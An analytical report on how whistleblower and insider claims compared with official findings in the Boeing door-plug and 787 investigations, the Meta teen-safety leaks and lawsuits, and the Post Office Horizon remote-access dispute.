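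Investigators therefore pieced together the timing from emails, text messages, photographs, timecards and badge logs. On 17 September someone warned in the factory's message log that the record had to be written before any removal. At 7 a.m. the next day, another entry recorded, with the door manager as the source, that a mechanic was opening the door. The plug was open by late that morning and stayed open until at least 5.09 p.m. on 19 September. A photograph that one employee texted to another at about 6.39 p.m. shows it closed, with no bolts in the three visible bolt positions. No one from the door team was on duty at that time.

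Badge logs placed the manager and four of the team at the fuselage on the morning of the 18th. One of the four, a team lead, told investigators that the manager had asked him to open a "mid door", and that he had replied that a plug would need special tools, which he didn't have. The manager was on medical leave during the interviews and sent a written statement saying that he had no independent memory of asking for the plug to be opened and did not recall whether he had seen it open. The message log and the lead's account both suggest that the manager was trying to get the plug opened, but neither shows who opened it.

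The denials are hard to weigh. Boeing allowed only the door team to open plugs, so if staff followed that rule, at least one of the 24 team members' statements was false or mistaken. But someone outside the team may have opened the plug. An honest worker might also not have connected a job in September with the aircraft in the news in January, since the factory was building at least 30 a month. One interviewee, who led a team of test technicians, remembered finding a plug lying open on a stand and strapping it up out of the way. He had to check production records to work out that the plug was probably from the Alaska aircraft.

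Boeing concluded more from the interviews than they supported. In June 2024 its senior vice president of quality told reporters that "we know the move crew closed the plug", meaning the workers who prepare aircraft to leave the factory. At an NTSB hearing that August, she said this belief came from the interview transcripts. Investigators pointed out that the technician had strapped up the plug on 18 September, a day before the final closure, and she agreed that the interviews did not show who had closed it. By then the NTSB had cut off Boeing's access to new investigative material because the company had released information without permission.

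Because the NTSB did not know who opened the plug, it could not determine whether that person had been trained to create a removal record. The interviews were much more useful in helping it explain why such a mistake was likely.

### What the interviews revealed about the factory

Boeing taught door work on the job, with no list of tasks to master and no record of who had learned what, so investigators had to ask the workers about their experience. Of the five door team members they interviewed, one had about 25 years' experience with 737 doors and believed he was the only person proficient on every type. He was on leave on both days. The other four had less than two years' experience each, and none had ever opened a plug. Boeing's records make this plausible, because the Renton factory had documented opening or removing plugs on only six aircraft between the start of 2022 and the work on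 the Alaska aircraft.

The interviews also helped to explain why removals went unrecorded. Boeing's instruction on recording them was more than 50 pages long and listed more exceptions than cases that required a record. Boeing executives described it as complex. Boeing and the FAA already knew that people were not following it, because it had featured in 16 regulatory compliance issues between 2018 and 2023. Employees had also filed 35 reports about it through Speak Up, Boeing's internal reporting system, between January 2019 and April 2024. Yet FAA auditors did not cite the instruction in any of the 68 alleged violations they recorded at Renton in the year to September 2023.

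Some of the paperwork that did exist was wrong. On 6 September a mechanic and an inspector, both contractors for Spirit, recorded that the rivets had been replaced. The same day Boeing's quality staff wrote that the rivets were "just painted over". A Spirit manager later testified that the mechanic had confused two aircraft. The Boeing inspector who gave the final sign-off on 20 September told investigators that she had checked the earlier signatures, not the aircraft. An investigator using only the signed forms could have been misled about the repair.

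The most quotable interviews about pressure and safety culture were bleaker than the interviews as a whole. Fortune (2024) reported that a member of the door team called Boeing's safety culture "garbage" and said that workers should not have been asked to open plugs. SupplyChainBrain quoted another worker as saying, "We were definitely trying to put out too much product." But the NTSB found that most of the production staff who mentioned pressure did not consider it undue, and that none said they had been pressured to do work beyond their abilities. Most also felt comfortable raising concerns with their managers, though a few feared that doing so would count against them.

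The NTSB recognised that this was a small sample and prepared a survey of Boeing's workforce for October 2024, but workers went on strike for seven weeks. In December the NTSB dropped the survey because it thought the answers would no longer reflect conditions in September 2023, and it concluded that it could not assess Boeing's safety culture.

### The dispute over names

Two months after the accident, Homendy told the Senate Commerce Committee that Boeing had still not supplied the names of the 25 people who worked on doors. Boeing said it had provided some names early on, including those of door specialists, and had now provided the full list after a recent request. Both accounts can be true if the first list was incomplete. Boeing also said that if nobody had documented the removal, there would be no documents to share. The NTSB later found no record of the removal, which supports this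 explanation.

Later that month, Homendy wrote to the committee that the attention the dispute had drawn to front-line workers' names could discourage Boeing employees from giving investigators information.

Workers at the factory had reason to be cautious. Boeing moved two members of the door crew from Renton to its plant in Everett, and by August they were on administrative leave, as Rosenblatt reported in *NTSB chair* (2024). One of them called the new posting "Boeing prison", and Homendy called the move retaliation. Boeing managers at the hearing said they did not know about the situation. Rosenblatt wrote that the two were probably involved in removing the plug, but the NTSB's final report, ten months later, did not identify anyone involved.

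The door team lead told investigators that he felt exposed to reprisal while the company was trying to find out who had opened the plug. The NTSB acknowledged that anyone who knew more would not have felt comfortable saying so in that environment. The workers' denials that they knew more are therefore weaker evidence than they would be at a company whose staff felt safe.

### The anonymous comment

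A self-described Boeing insider had already volunteered a public explanation of how the bolts came to be missing, in a comment under an article on the aviation site Leeham News that emptywheel (2024) dates to about 16 January. Gates reported in *Boeing mechanics in Renton mis-installed piece that blew off plane, whistleblower says* that a Renton mechanic and a former production manager had confirmed the comment's description of how such repairs work and which computer systems Boeing uses. That made the writer credible as an insider but did not confirm what had happened to this aircraft. Readers can check the main claims against the NTSB's final report.

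| The insider's claim | What the NTSB reported | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The four bolts were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft | The bolt holes and factory photograph support this | Confirmed |
| Boeing's formal system had no entry for a removal | Boeing found no removal record anywhere | Confirmed |
| A Boeing inspector found that Spirit's team had painted over the rivets | Boeing's records contain this finding | Confirmed |
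| Somebody decided that merely opening the plug did not require a removal record | Nobody could say why there was no record | Unresolved |

Overall, the disclosure counts as confirmed. The insider commented only after the accident on flight 1282, seems to have been reading Boeing's records rather than describing a job they had seen, and did not name who had done the work. Even so, the comment was very informative. The NTSB had already raised the possibility of missing bolts, but the insider also explained the paperwork failure. Seven weeks after the comment, Homendy was still telling senators that she did not know whether the removal documents existed.

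### Gaps in the 787

In January 2024, Boeing engineer Sam Salehpour raised concerns with the FAA about a different aircraft, the 787. He alleged that workers used excessive force to pull sections of the fuselage together, which could cause fatigue, or tiny cracks that might eventually make the structure fail. According to ArcaMax's *Boeing says no 787 safety risk after whistleblower raises troubling claims*, he cited Boeing's detailed inspections of 26 aircraft, which he said showed oversized gaps in nearly 99% of cases.

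Boeing disputed both the measurements and the danger. Fortune (2024) reported that, according to Boeing officials, the gaps remaining when workers applied the normal force were no more than 0.005 inches 99% of the time. The officials also argued that the 787's carbon-composite skin is nearly immune to the fatigue that weakens aluminium. Boeing had put a test aircraft through 165,000 simulated flights without structural damage, and said this aircraft had the same kind of gaps. In other tests, engineers deliberately damaged the structure, and the damage did not spread.

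The tests are serious evidence about safety, but how well they apply to later aircraft depends on whether those aircraft had larger gaps or needed more force. They also do not show whether Boeing met its own production limits. On that point, Salehpour had some earlier support. Michigan Public (2024) noted that the FAA had halted 787 deliveries in 2021 after finding flaws that included unacceptable gaps between fuselage panels.

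The FAA investigated Salehpour's allegations. His lawyer later wrote that an FAA investigator had told her the final report was finished, and that she understood from the investigator's comments that the agency had substantiated many of the concerns. She asked the FAA to release the report, according to AirlineGeeks' *Lawyer Calls on FAA to Release Report on Boeing 787*. Her interpretation of that conversation is much weaker evidence than the report would be.

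A more recent FAA directive concerns a different part of the 787, a joint between the wing and the body. Boeing investigated the joint and concluded that gaps there might have exceeded engineering limits and that workers might have used high forces to close them. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2026) then required repeated inspections because the errors could lead to fatigue cracks, as de Vries reported in *FAA Orders Repeat Wing Inspections on Boeing 787s Over a Manufacturing Defect* (2026). The directive makes the mechanism Salehpour described harder to dismiss, though it doesn't establish that the fuselage joints are unsafe.

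Salehpour's claims are therefore partly confirmed. The FAA had found unacceptable fuselage gaps before he came forward, but it is still unresolved whether they endanger the aircraft. In July 2026 the FAA (2026) let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for all new 787s, citing eight months of consistent production quality. That decision is reassuring about new aircraft, but it is little evidence about the older ones that prompted his complaint.

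## Facebook and Instagram: from leaked research to sworn testimony

The anonymous commenter on the door plug described Boeing's records but did not publish them. Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied her employer's records and gave them to regulators and journalists in 2021. Many concerned the effects of Facebook and Instagram, which the company also owns, on their users. The company renamed itself Meta that October. Over the next five years, state officials, lawyers and juries examined the same subject using depositions, court testimony and company files obtained in discovery. Readers can therefore see what each source added to the leak and how much of the leak proved accurate.

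### What Haugen disclosed

Haugen said her evidence came from "tens of thousands of pages" of internal research, according to Whistleblower Network News. She used it to file complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed American companies tell investors. The complaints accused the company of misleading investors about subjects including political division, teenagers' mental health and human trafficking (Hendrix, 2021, *Facebook Whistleblower Files Disclosures with SEC*). Such complaints are usually confidential, but the television programme 60 Minutes published some of them (Sherry, 2021, *Facebook whistleblower asserts company concealed the extent of harm it causes*). Fortune (2021) reported that some of the documents also went to the attorneys general of California, Massachusetts, Nebraska, Tennessee and Vermont. Two groups of news organisations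 received copies with the names of users and junior employees blacked out.

The slides that drew most attention summarised research on teenagers from October and November 2019. One was headlined "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Another reported that, among teenagers who had thought about suicide, 13% in Britain and 6% in the United States traced those thoughts to Instagram. A third reported that teenagers blamed Instagram for rising anxiety and depression.

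In March 2021, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told a congressional hearing that research the company had seen showed that using social apps to connect with people could benefit mental health. His statement was accurate, since the slides included positive findings, but it omitted the negative ones.

Haugen's other main subject was ranking, the software that decides which posts each user sees and in what order. In her written *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021), she told a Senate subcommittee that the company put profit before safety and that the resulting system amplified division and extremism. She also said outsiders could not check how the system worked, comparing them to car regulators who could only watch cars drive down the highway.

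Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, pointed out that Haugen had not worked on child safety or Instagram and had no direct knowledge of the subject. This matches her own account of her career, in which she worked on political misinformation and then on counter-espionage. That is a reason to be cautious about her interpretation, but not about the slides, which other employees wrote.

### Meta's objection

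Meta's head of research, Raychoudhury (2021), in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, replied that The Wall Street Journal, which first reported on the documents, had mischaracterised the research. The "one in three" were not a third of all teenage girls. They were a third of the girls who had already said they were struggling with their body image. On the other 11 of the 12 issues covered, more of the girls who had the problem said that Instagram made it better than said it made it worse. Raychoudhury gave enough figures to set out five of the issues:

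| Problem the girls reported | Instagram made it better | No impact | Made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | 38% | 49% | 13% (the remainder) |
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | 32.5% (the remainder) |

Three days later Meta published two sets of slides with its own note beside each one. Input's *Facebook publishes heavily annotated research on Instagram's toxicity* reports that Meta did so only after the Journal warned that it was about to publish them itself.

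According to Facebook's notes on the November 2019 slides, Facebook asked each user six randomly chosen yes-or-no questions about problems they might have had in the past 30 days, on Instagram or anywhere else. People who said yes to at least one then answered further questions about only one of their problems. This left fewer than 150 teenage girls, spread over six countries, answering questions about body image. Meta did not pick these girls at random, but even a random sample of 150 would give the "one in three" figure a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points either way.

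The suicide figures were weaker still, resting on just 16 teenagers according to Facebook's notes on the October 2019 slides. The graph left out teenagers who reported no problems, and those who had problems but said none had started on Instagram. The second omission alone roughly doubled the percentages. Of the more than 2,500 teenagers surveyed, about 0.6% said they had suicidal thoughts that began on Instagram, which Meta rounded up to 1%.

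Both ways of counting are valid. Dividing by all teenagers gives the share who are affected, and dividing by suicidal teenagers gives the share of them who blame Instagram. But the graph used neither denominator, and 16 people are too few to estimate either share reliably.

The finding that teenagers blamed Instagram for anxiety and depression came from focus groups and interviews with 40 teenagers, whom Meta had recruited because they were struggling. The slide called this reaction "unprompted". But according to Meta's note on another slide, the moderators' script included a question about how social media could make someone's mental health worse. The teenagers may have blamed Instagram before anyone asked that question, but the discussion was partly about harm.

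Independent researchers shared some of Meta's doubts. Candice Odgers, a psychologist, told NPR (*Facebook's own data is not as conclusive as you think*, 2021) that most teenagers say social media harms them when researchers ask, but that studies using objective measures find little or no connection between social media and harm. Vicky Rideout, who studies young people and media, found in a nationally representative survey that 43% said social media usually made them feel better when they were depressed, stressed or anxious, while 17% said it made them feel worse.

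Meta was therefore right that the slides could not show how many teenagers Instagram harmed, or whether it harmed them at all. It had less reason to blame the Journal. In the sentence Raychoudhury quoted, the newspaper said the slide summarised research about girls "who experience the issues", a condition the slide's own headline left out.

Meta also overstated the findings in Instagram's favor. Raychoudhury wrote that the slide showed Instagram helping many teenagers, but this claim relied on the same small, unrepresentative set of opinions. The survey's limits apply as much to the finding that Instagram makes girls less lonely as to the finding that it makes them feel worse about their bodies.

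The slides misled outsiders because they used short headlines and did not repeat the caveats. The researchers were presenting to colleagues who already knew how the survey worked.

The researchers resented Meta's notes. *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief from six school districts suing Meta and other social media companies, quotes some of their reactions. One researcher said in a deposition that the notes made it sound as though "I was just guessing". But in an internal message that the brief quotes on the same point, someone at Meta conceded part of the company's case: "I understand why they have to defend against the causal claim externally." That person complained that Meta would not take responsibility for bad experiences it could have reduced.

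Sworn testimony did not correct the numbers. The brief repeats the 6% figure for suicidal thoughts, citing the deposition of the survey's author, without mentioning the 16 respondents. It also repeats the "1 in 3 teen girls" headline and attributes it to a survey of 22,410 users. The identical wording suggests that this is the November 2019 study. If so, fewer than 150 of those users were girls who answered the question.

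### What discovery added

The leak led fairly directly to the lawsuits. A coalition of eight states began investigating Meta after the 2021 newspaper reports, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The coalition included all five states whose attorneys general had received Haugen's documents. Twenty-nine states sued in 2023. School districts and families brought their own cases, and the federal court in northern California handled many of them together.

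Discovery gave the plaintiffs access to much larger Meta studies than those that had leaked. In one internal survey of more than 50,000 Instagram users, 48% of teenage girls said they often or always compared their appearance with other people's on the app. Another, of 100,000 people, found that about one in ten often or always experienced "negative social comparison", or feeling worse about oneself after seeing others. The complaint about small samples largely doesn't apply to these surveys, but they still rely on what users said about themselves, so they don't show that Instagram caused the feelings.

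Meta designed an internal study called Project Mercury to deal with that problem. In late 2019 it planned to ask a randomly chosen group of people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month, while others carried on as usual. It would then work with the survey firm Nielsen to compare the two groups' well-being, news reading and social lives. Choosing people at random matters because heavy users may differ from light users in ways that have nothing to do with Facebook.

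In pilot tests, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta stopped the project and argued internally that bad press had biased the participants' answers. Nick Clegg, who ran its global public policy, questioned whether that could explain the whole effect. One employee wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that if Meta kept quiet and the results leaked, it would look like a tobacco company that knew cigarettes were harmful.

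Stone told Reuters in November 2025 that Meta had stopped the study because its method was flawed. He said the plaintiffs were relying on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions". Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against Meta, reprinted the Reuters article in its press release *Bombshell Emails Expose Meta’s Laissez Faire Sex Trafficking Policy, Lies to Congress* (2025).

The objection about method has some merit. People know whether they have given up Facebook, and those who have read that it is bad for them may expect to feel better without it. Random selection doesn't remove that expectation. But Meta knew this when it designed the study, which its staff had described as much better than outside research. Measuring behaviour as well as mood, or running the study for the full month, would have given a better answer than stopping it. The result is stronger evidence of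 harm than anything in the leaked slides, but it comes from a one-week pilot that studied Facebook rather than Instagram, and the plaintiffs' account doesn't give the number or ages of the participants.

The school districts used Mercury to accuse Meta of lying to Congress. In December 2020, senators asked in writing whether Facebook could determine if greater use of its platform by teenage girls correlated with increased signs of depression. They also asked the same about anxiety. Meta answered "No" to both questions.

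The plaintiffs' evidence doesn't quite prove that these answers were false. The pilot measured what happened when people stopped using Facebook and, as far as the brief shows, did not look at teenage girls separately. The 2019 slides recorded teenagers' opinions about causes, not whether heavier users were more depressed. But even if the answers were literally true, they were seriously incomplete, because any senator who read "No" would have assumed that Meta had nothing relevant to share, when it had quite a lot.

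The plaintiffs' brief also describes how ranking works, which Haugen had said outsiders could not find out. The software takes in signals about the user and the post, such as how long the user has spent in Instagram's Explore section over the past 84 days. From these it predicts how likely the user is to do various things, such as share the post or watch at least 95% of a video. It then multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds them up:

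score = weight₁ × P(user shares the post) + weight₂ × P(user watches nearly all of it) + …

The user sees the post with the highest score, and the software repeats the process for the next one. It scores each post separately, so it wouldn't detect that it had shown someone twenty posts in a row about dieting. According to an internal document, users spent 40% more time in the app each day after Meta changed to a ranked feed. This supports Haugen's claim that ranking served the company's commercial interests. Her claim that it amplified extremism needs other evidence, because time spent in the app doesn't show what people were looking at.

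Discovery was most useful for showing what managers did with the research. In late 2019 an Instagram researcher recommended making all teenagers' accounts private by default, so that strangers could not easily contact them. Meta asked its growth team to estimate the effect on usage. By August 2020 the policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams recommended launching the change. Only the growth team opposed it, predicting that it would reduce the number of daily teenage users by 2.2% within five years. Meta did not launch it that year because, according to one internal document, "the growth impact was too high".

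In March 2021 Meta introduced a weaker version, which preselected the private option on a screen shown to new users under 16. It didn't extend private accounts to all teenagers until the end of 2024. The leaked slides were less useful for judging Haugen's claim that Meta chose profit over safety, because a survey can't show why managers rejected a proposal.

The plaintiff school districts overstated the consequences, however. Private accounts would prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in direct messages, according to an internal estimate. The districts multiplied this by 365 and said that a year's delay had led to 1.9 billion unwanted interactions "between adults and minors". They assumed that the number stayed the same every day and that every unwanted message to a teenager came from an adult.

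Discovery had limits too. The brief is one side's attempt to persuade a judge to send the case to trial, and the documents it quoted were still sealed when it became public. Hughes and Yuan (2025) reported in *Meta's US discovery battles over classified documents continue to grow* that Meta also tried to withhold documents about its lawyers' alleged efforts to cover up research on young users. The court's discovery deadline prevented the school districts from properly examining whether the teenage accounts Meta introduced in 2024 worked. Discovery was also slow. The public did not learn of the 2020 Mercury results until 2025.

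The leak may have made later documents less informative. When Meta planned a 2023 study that would follow 4,000 American teenagers over a school year, someone objected to giving it the catchy acronym MYST because "That makes things sound more interesting when/if it leaks." A duller name does little harm, but staff who write with a leak in mind may also leave out the blunt judgements that made the 2019 slides informative.

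### Vaishnavi Jayakumar and the "17x" policy

The most widely reported claim in the brief came from the deposition of Vaishnavi Jayakumar, formerly Instagram's head of safety and well-being. She described a "17x" policy for accounts involved in what the brief calls the "trafficking of humans for sex". She said an account could commit 16 violations "for prostitution and sexual solicitation" and Meta would suspend it on the 17th. She called this a very high threshold by industry standards.

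The brief supports this claim with an internal document and dates other parts of that document to 2020. The claim is one of the better-supported ones in the case, since a former manager made it under oath and a record from before the lawsuits seems to match it. Stone replied that Meta's current policy was to remove accounts as soon as anyone flagged them for sex trafficking. He was describing the policy in 2025, so both statements can be true.

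It is less clear which offences the policy covered. Someone who advertises prostitution has not necessarily trafficked anyone, and Jayakumar's explanation mentions only prostitution and solicitation. The quoted phrase about trafficking suggests that the policy covered trafficking as well. If so, "17 strikes for sex trafficking" is accurate, but most of the account holders may have done something less serious. The full policy would show which offences counted.

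Reuters also reported that a document had described the threshold as "very, very, very high". The brief attributes those words, with one fewer "very", to Jayakumar's deposition. Reuters's slip is small, but it makes her opinion that the threshold was unusually high look like Meta's judgement of itself. The document does appear to corroborate the number 17.

Jayakumar gave other evidence that is easier to check. She said that in March 2020 Instagram had no specific option for reporting images of child sexual abuse, that she had raised this several times, and that colleagues told her it would be too much work. An employee's message from the time supports her account that the option was missing, as does a picture of Instagram's reporting menu, which offered choices for spam, intellectual property and the promotion of firearms. Any user could have found the gap by opening that menu, but only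 an insider could say that the company knew about it and why it had not acted.

### Former staff and serving executives under oath

It is unclear whether subpoenas compelled Jayakumar and other former employees to give depositions. Both they and Meta's current executives testified under oath, but the executives had more to lose by conceding that the company had put growth before safety.

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director and one of the main witnesses against Meta, said in his deposition that only 1% of people who had a bad experience on Instagram finished reporting it through the app. If that is right, a regulator who relied on the number of reports would see about a hundredth of the problem. An internal survey from July 2021 also suggests that reports understate the problem. It found that 13% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the previous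 seven days, mostly from strangers.

Béjar also testified that from 2012 to 2015 Meta had a "don't ask, don't tell" policy about children under 13, whom its rules barred from Instagram. Later internal documents make this plausible. One from 2018 includes an estimate that 4 million children under 13 were using Instagram in 2015, about 30% of Americans aged 10 to 12.

At the states' trial in Oakland, California, in August 2026, Béjar told the jury that Meta consistently put profit ahead of safety, the Associated Press reported. The documents don't establish that Meta did so consistently. The decision on private accounts is a clear example of what he meant, but one example can't show how Meta made all its decisions, and Meta did eventually introduce the protection.

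Zuckerberg's deposition was useful mainly for what he conceded. An email to him had reported a 2018 survey of 20,000 American Facebook users, which found that 3.1% had severe "problematic use" and 55% had a mild form. Asked about the severe cases, he agreed that 3% of billions of people was "a lot of people". He also said he had seen headlines in 2017 about former Facebook president Sean Parker's criticism that the company deliberately captured people's attention, but had not looked into the claim. "I don't need to investigate that," he said. His testimony shows that the research had reached him and that he had chosen not to follow up a public warning, neither of which the leaked slides could show.

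His evidence about children under 13 was consistent. In the deposition he acknowledged that he was generally aware some lied about their age to get round the rules. In February 2026 he told a jury in Los Angeles that the rule was hard to enforce because a "meaningful number" of people lied, according to CBS News' *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law*. He and Béjar therefore agreed that young children were using Instagram, but they disagreed about whether Meta had tried hard enough to stop them.

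Testimony about addiction followed a similar pattern. At the New Mexico trial, Meta's executives acknowledged "problematic use" but did not accept that social media addiction exists. The plaintiffs' brief quotes an internal exchange in which one person asked whether to call it addiction and another replied, "we would never want to say that!" Meta had a respectable reason for caution, since researchers have not agreed on a definition. But an investigator who asked executives only about "addiction" would have heard repeated denials and might have missed the surveys.

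Meta told the public that at most 3.1% of American Facebook users experienced problematic use. The school districts called this false, citing the 55% with mild symptoms. But Meta's internal definition required both a loss of control and harm to some part of life, "very often" or "all the time", and the mild cases may not have met it. A revised 2019 survey of 42,000 people is better evidence for the plaintiffs. It put problematic use at 12.5% worldwide, and according to the brief, Meta never published that result.

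The plaintiffs chose all these excerpts, so the excerpts can't show how truthful either group was overall. Some of Meta's witnesses may not have known enough to answer. In 2025 the states and Meta went to court over whether three people Meta had named to speak for it were properly prepared for their depositions (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Resolving Dispute*, 2025).

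### New Mexico's decoy accounts

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, began his case against Meta without an insider. His investigators created accounts for fictional children and recorded what happened. The accounts received sexually explicit images even when the fictional children had shown no interest in them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Jurors Weigh $2 Billion Fine in New Mexico Kid Safety Trial* (2026). The investigators also created a Facebook account for a fictional mother who offered her 13-year-old daughter for trafficking, and Meta failed to disable it.

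Neither Haugen nor Jayakumar could supply this kind of evidence. It did not depend on anyone's memory, loyalty or grievance, and Meta could not say that outsiders had misunderstood a slide. Another state could repeat the test, or the same investigators could run it again after Meta said it had fixed the problem. The comparison of ignition switches in the GM case was similar in that respect.

A few decoys can show that something happens but not how often, and the investigators decided how the fictional users behaved. For instance, the mother's account showed that Meta's system had missed one flagrant offer, but gave no idea how many it caught. The decoys also could not show what Meta's executives knew. Torrez had accused the company of hiding what it knew, so he still needed documents and witnesses from inside.

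The jury in Santa Fe saw internal correspondence and heard from executives, engineers and former employees who had become whistleblowers. On 4 March 2026 it watched a recording of Zuckerberg's deposition.

### The verdict and the settlement

On 24 March 2026 the New Mexico jury found that Meta had wilfully broken the state's consumer protection law by deceiving people and by taking unfair advantage of children. It found 37,500 violations of each kind, and at the maximum of $5,000 per violation the penalty came to $375 million. The state had asked for more than $2 billion, based on an estimated 208,700 teenage users (Dinzeo, Hughes and Swift, 2026, *Meta faces $375m penalty as jury finds liability*). Meta said it would appeal. In a second phase, a judge would consider whether Meta had also created a public nuisance and should have to change its products.

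The verdict is better evidence than a brief by one side because the 12 or so jurors heard both sides and thought Meta had misled the public. But they considered statements by Zuckerberg, Instagram's head Adam Mosseri and Meta's head of safety, along with a checklist of facts that Meta had allegedly failed to disclose, so readers can't tell from the total of 37,500 violations which statement the jurors found misleading or which witness they believed. The verdict also did not settle whether Instagram makes teenagers depressed, because both counts concerned how Meta had treated consumers.

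At the same time, a Los Angeles jury was considering something closer to that question, namely whether Meta and YouTube had been negligent and had contributed substantially to the mental health problems of one young woman, known as K.G.M. It was still deliberating when the New Mexico jury returned its verdict. A decision about one person's illness, either way, would be weak evidence of the average effect on millions of teenagers.

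The states' case in Oakland came closest to testing the evidence that had started with Haugen. The judge refused Meta's request to rule in its favour without a trial, but her ruling decided very little about honesty. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) notes that neither side had identified the specific statements alleged to be deceptive, so the judge made no findings about them and told the states to name them before trial.

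The trial began in August 2026 and lasted little more than a week. On 26 August Meta agreed to pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and some US territories up to $17.1 billion, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026). Under the proposed settlement, Meta would also limit children's daily time on Instagram and Facebook, stop sending them notifications during school hours, strengthen its age checks and restrict features such as "like" counts. Florida's attorney general called the deal a "weak payoff attempt" (Eastman, *Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Multistate Settlement Over Alleged Harm*, 2026).

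Meta had reasons to settle even if it thought most of the claims were wrong, so the size of the payment can't be treated as a confession. Meta had said in a court filing that the penalties could reach $1.4 trillion. Legal experts thought this unlikely or even impossible, but a small chance of losing a fraction of that sum could justify paying $17.1 billion, which was less than a tenth of Meta's 2025 revenue. The states got money and product changes without the risk of losing.

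The settlement also ended the questioning. Mosseri had only begun testifying the evening before, and Zuckerberg, whom the Oakland jury expected to hear, had not yet testified. The jury never decided whether Meta had deceived anyone about the research that Haugen copied.

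## The Post Office Horizon software: an insider contradicted by company witnesses

In a British case about the Post Office's accounting software, a former engineer at Fujitsu, the software's supplier, and the company contradicted each other on whether its staff could remotely change a branch's accounts without the person running the branch knowing. A judge ruled on who was right, whereas the Oakland jury never had to choose between Meta's witnesses.

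### Horizon and the prosecutions

Post Office branches use Horizon to serve customers and keep their accounts. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) dates its introduction to between September 1999 and early 2002. Sub-postmasters, who run branches under contract, had to compare the cash in the branch with Horizon's figure every four or five weeks:

shortfall = cash Horizon expected − cash counted

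The Post Office generally held sub-postmasters responsible for shortfalls. It demanded the money and often prosecuted them for theft, fraud or false accounting, using Horizon's figures as evidence. Courts wrongly convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015, about 700 of them in cases the Post Office brought itself. In 2024 Parliament passed a law to clear them as a group.

Remote access was only part of the problem, because bugs could create a false shortfall without anyone at Fujitsu changing the accounts. But if nobody outside the branch could alter its records, a shortfall was stronger evidence against the people who worked there.

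A group of sub-postmasters led by Alan Bates sued the Post Office. In *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”*, the High Court judge Fraser (2019) explained how branch records could be changed remotely. Until 2010, each branch stored its transactions on its own counter terminals, and messaging software called Riposte copied them to Fujitsu's data centres. Riposte also copied messages the other way, so support staff with the right permissions could insert a transaction at a data centre and have it appear in the branch's records. They did this mainly to repair faults.

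Each transaction had a counter number. Fujitsu's witnesses first said that inserted transactions always had a number above 32, which no real counter used, so anyone reading the records could spot them. But Fujitsu staff could use the number of a working counter. If someone was logged on there, Riposte added that person's user name, and the transaction looked as if the branch had entered it.

In 2010 Fujitsu moved the records to a central database and gave its support team a tool for adding correcting entries. The whole team also had a permission that let them add, edit or delete almost anything.

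### The answers, in order

| Date | Who answered, and how | Could Fujitsu change accounts unseen? |
|---|---|---|
| December 2007 | Fujitsu staff, in an internal error record | Yes: they planned a change the branch would not see |
| September 2012 | Fujitsu engineer Gareth Jenkins, to investigators hired by the Post Office | Staff "occasionally used" remote access; unclear whether branches knew |
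| January 2015 | Post Office staff, in an internal email | No |
| August 2015 | Former Fujitsu engineer Richard Roll, on the BBC | Yes |
| August 2015 | Post Office, in a public statement | No evidence of any remote alteration |
| July 2016 | Roll, in a witness statement | Yes, and the access was extensive |
| 2017 | Post Office, in its formal defence | Fujitsu could add transactions, but these were easy to identify |
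| November 2018 | Stephen Parker of Fujitsu, in a witness statement | No: Roll was "inaccurate and misleading" |
| January 2019 | Parker, in a second statement | Yes, on the pre-2010 system |
| December 2019 | Fraser, in his judgment | Yes |

In 2012, Ian Henderson was investigating complaints about Horizon for Second Sight, a firm the Post Office had hired. Jenkins, Fujitsu's lead engineer on the contract, told him at a meeting that year that staff occasionally used remote access. Henderson then asked for the complete 2008 emails of seven employees to find out whether sub-postmasters had known about it. He received only some of the emails, which were inconclusive, and the Post Office ended Second Sight's work in 2015.

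A willing insider had therefore given outsiders the main fact three years before the BBC programme, but they could not get the records needed to pursue it. Henderson later told Fraser that an agreement between the two sides had narrowed his evidence to the court.

In January 2015 the Post Office's chief executive, Paula Vennells, was preparing to appear before a parliamentary committee. She asked colleagues for "the true answer" on remote access, but added, "I need to say no it is not possible." A request like that is likely to get a reassuring reply whether or not the reply is true, so the reply is weak evidence. One colleague wrote that neither the Post Office nor Fujitsu could edit transactions without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. Another proposed a more detailed answer that described only the post-2010 system and left out the support team's powerful permission.

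Vennells may have believed what her staff told her. Fraser did not know what final answer she received or what she told the committee, and nobody in the email chain testified at the trial he presided over.

The Post Office's lawyer later told the court that very few people there had known about these routes into the accounts. Fujitsu's 2007 record names one Post Office employee who knew about a remote correction, so the organisation had the information even if the people who wrote its denials did not.

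### Richard Roll's evidence

Roll had been an aircraft electronics engineer in the Royal Air Force and then a programmer. From 2001 to 2004 he worked in Fujitsu's support centre at Bracknell, on problems that two earlier levels of support had failed to solve. He then retrained as a podiatrist. By the time he appeared on the BBC's *Panorama* in August 2015, he no longer depended on Fujitsu for his pay, and he was not one of the people suing the Post Office.

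The Post Office replied that the programme had shown nothing to contradict its position. It also said there was "overwhelming evidence" that users had caused the losses, in some cases dishonestly.

Roll gave more detail in his 2016 witness statement. He said support staff could change a branch's transactions while the sub-postmaster was working, without the sub-postmaster knowing. He also said that when staff could not find the cause of a discrepancy, they assumed the sub-postmaster was to blame.

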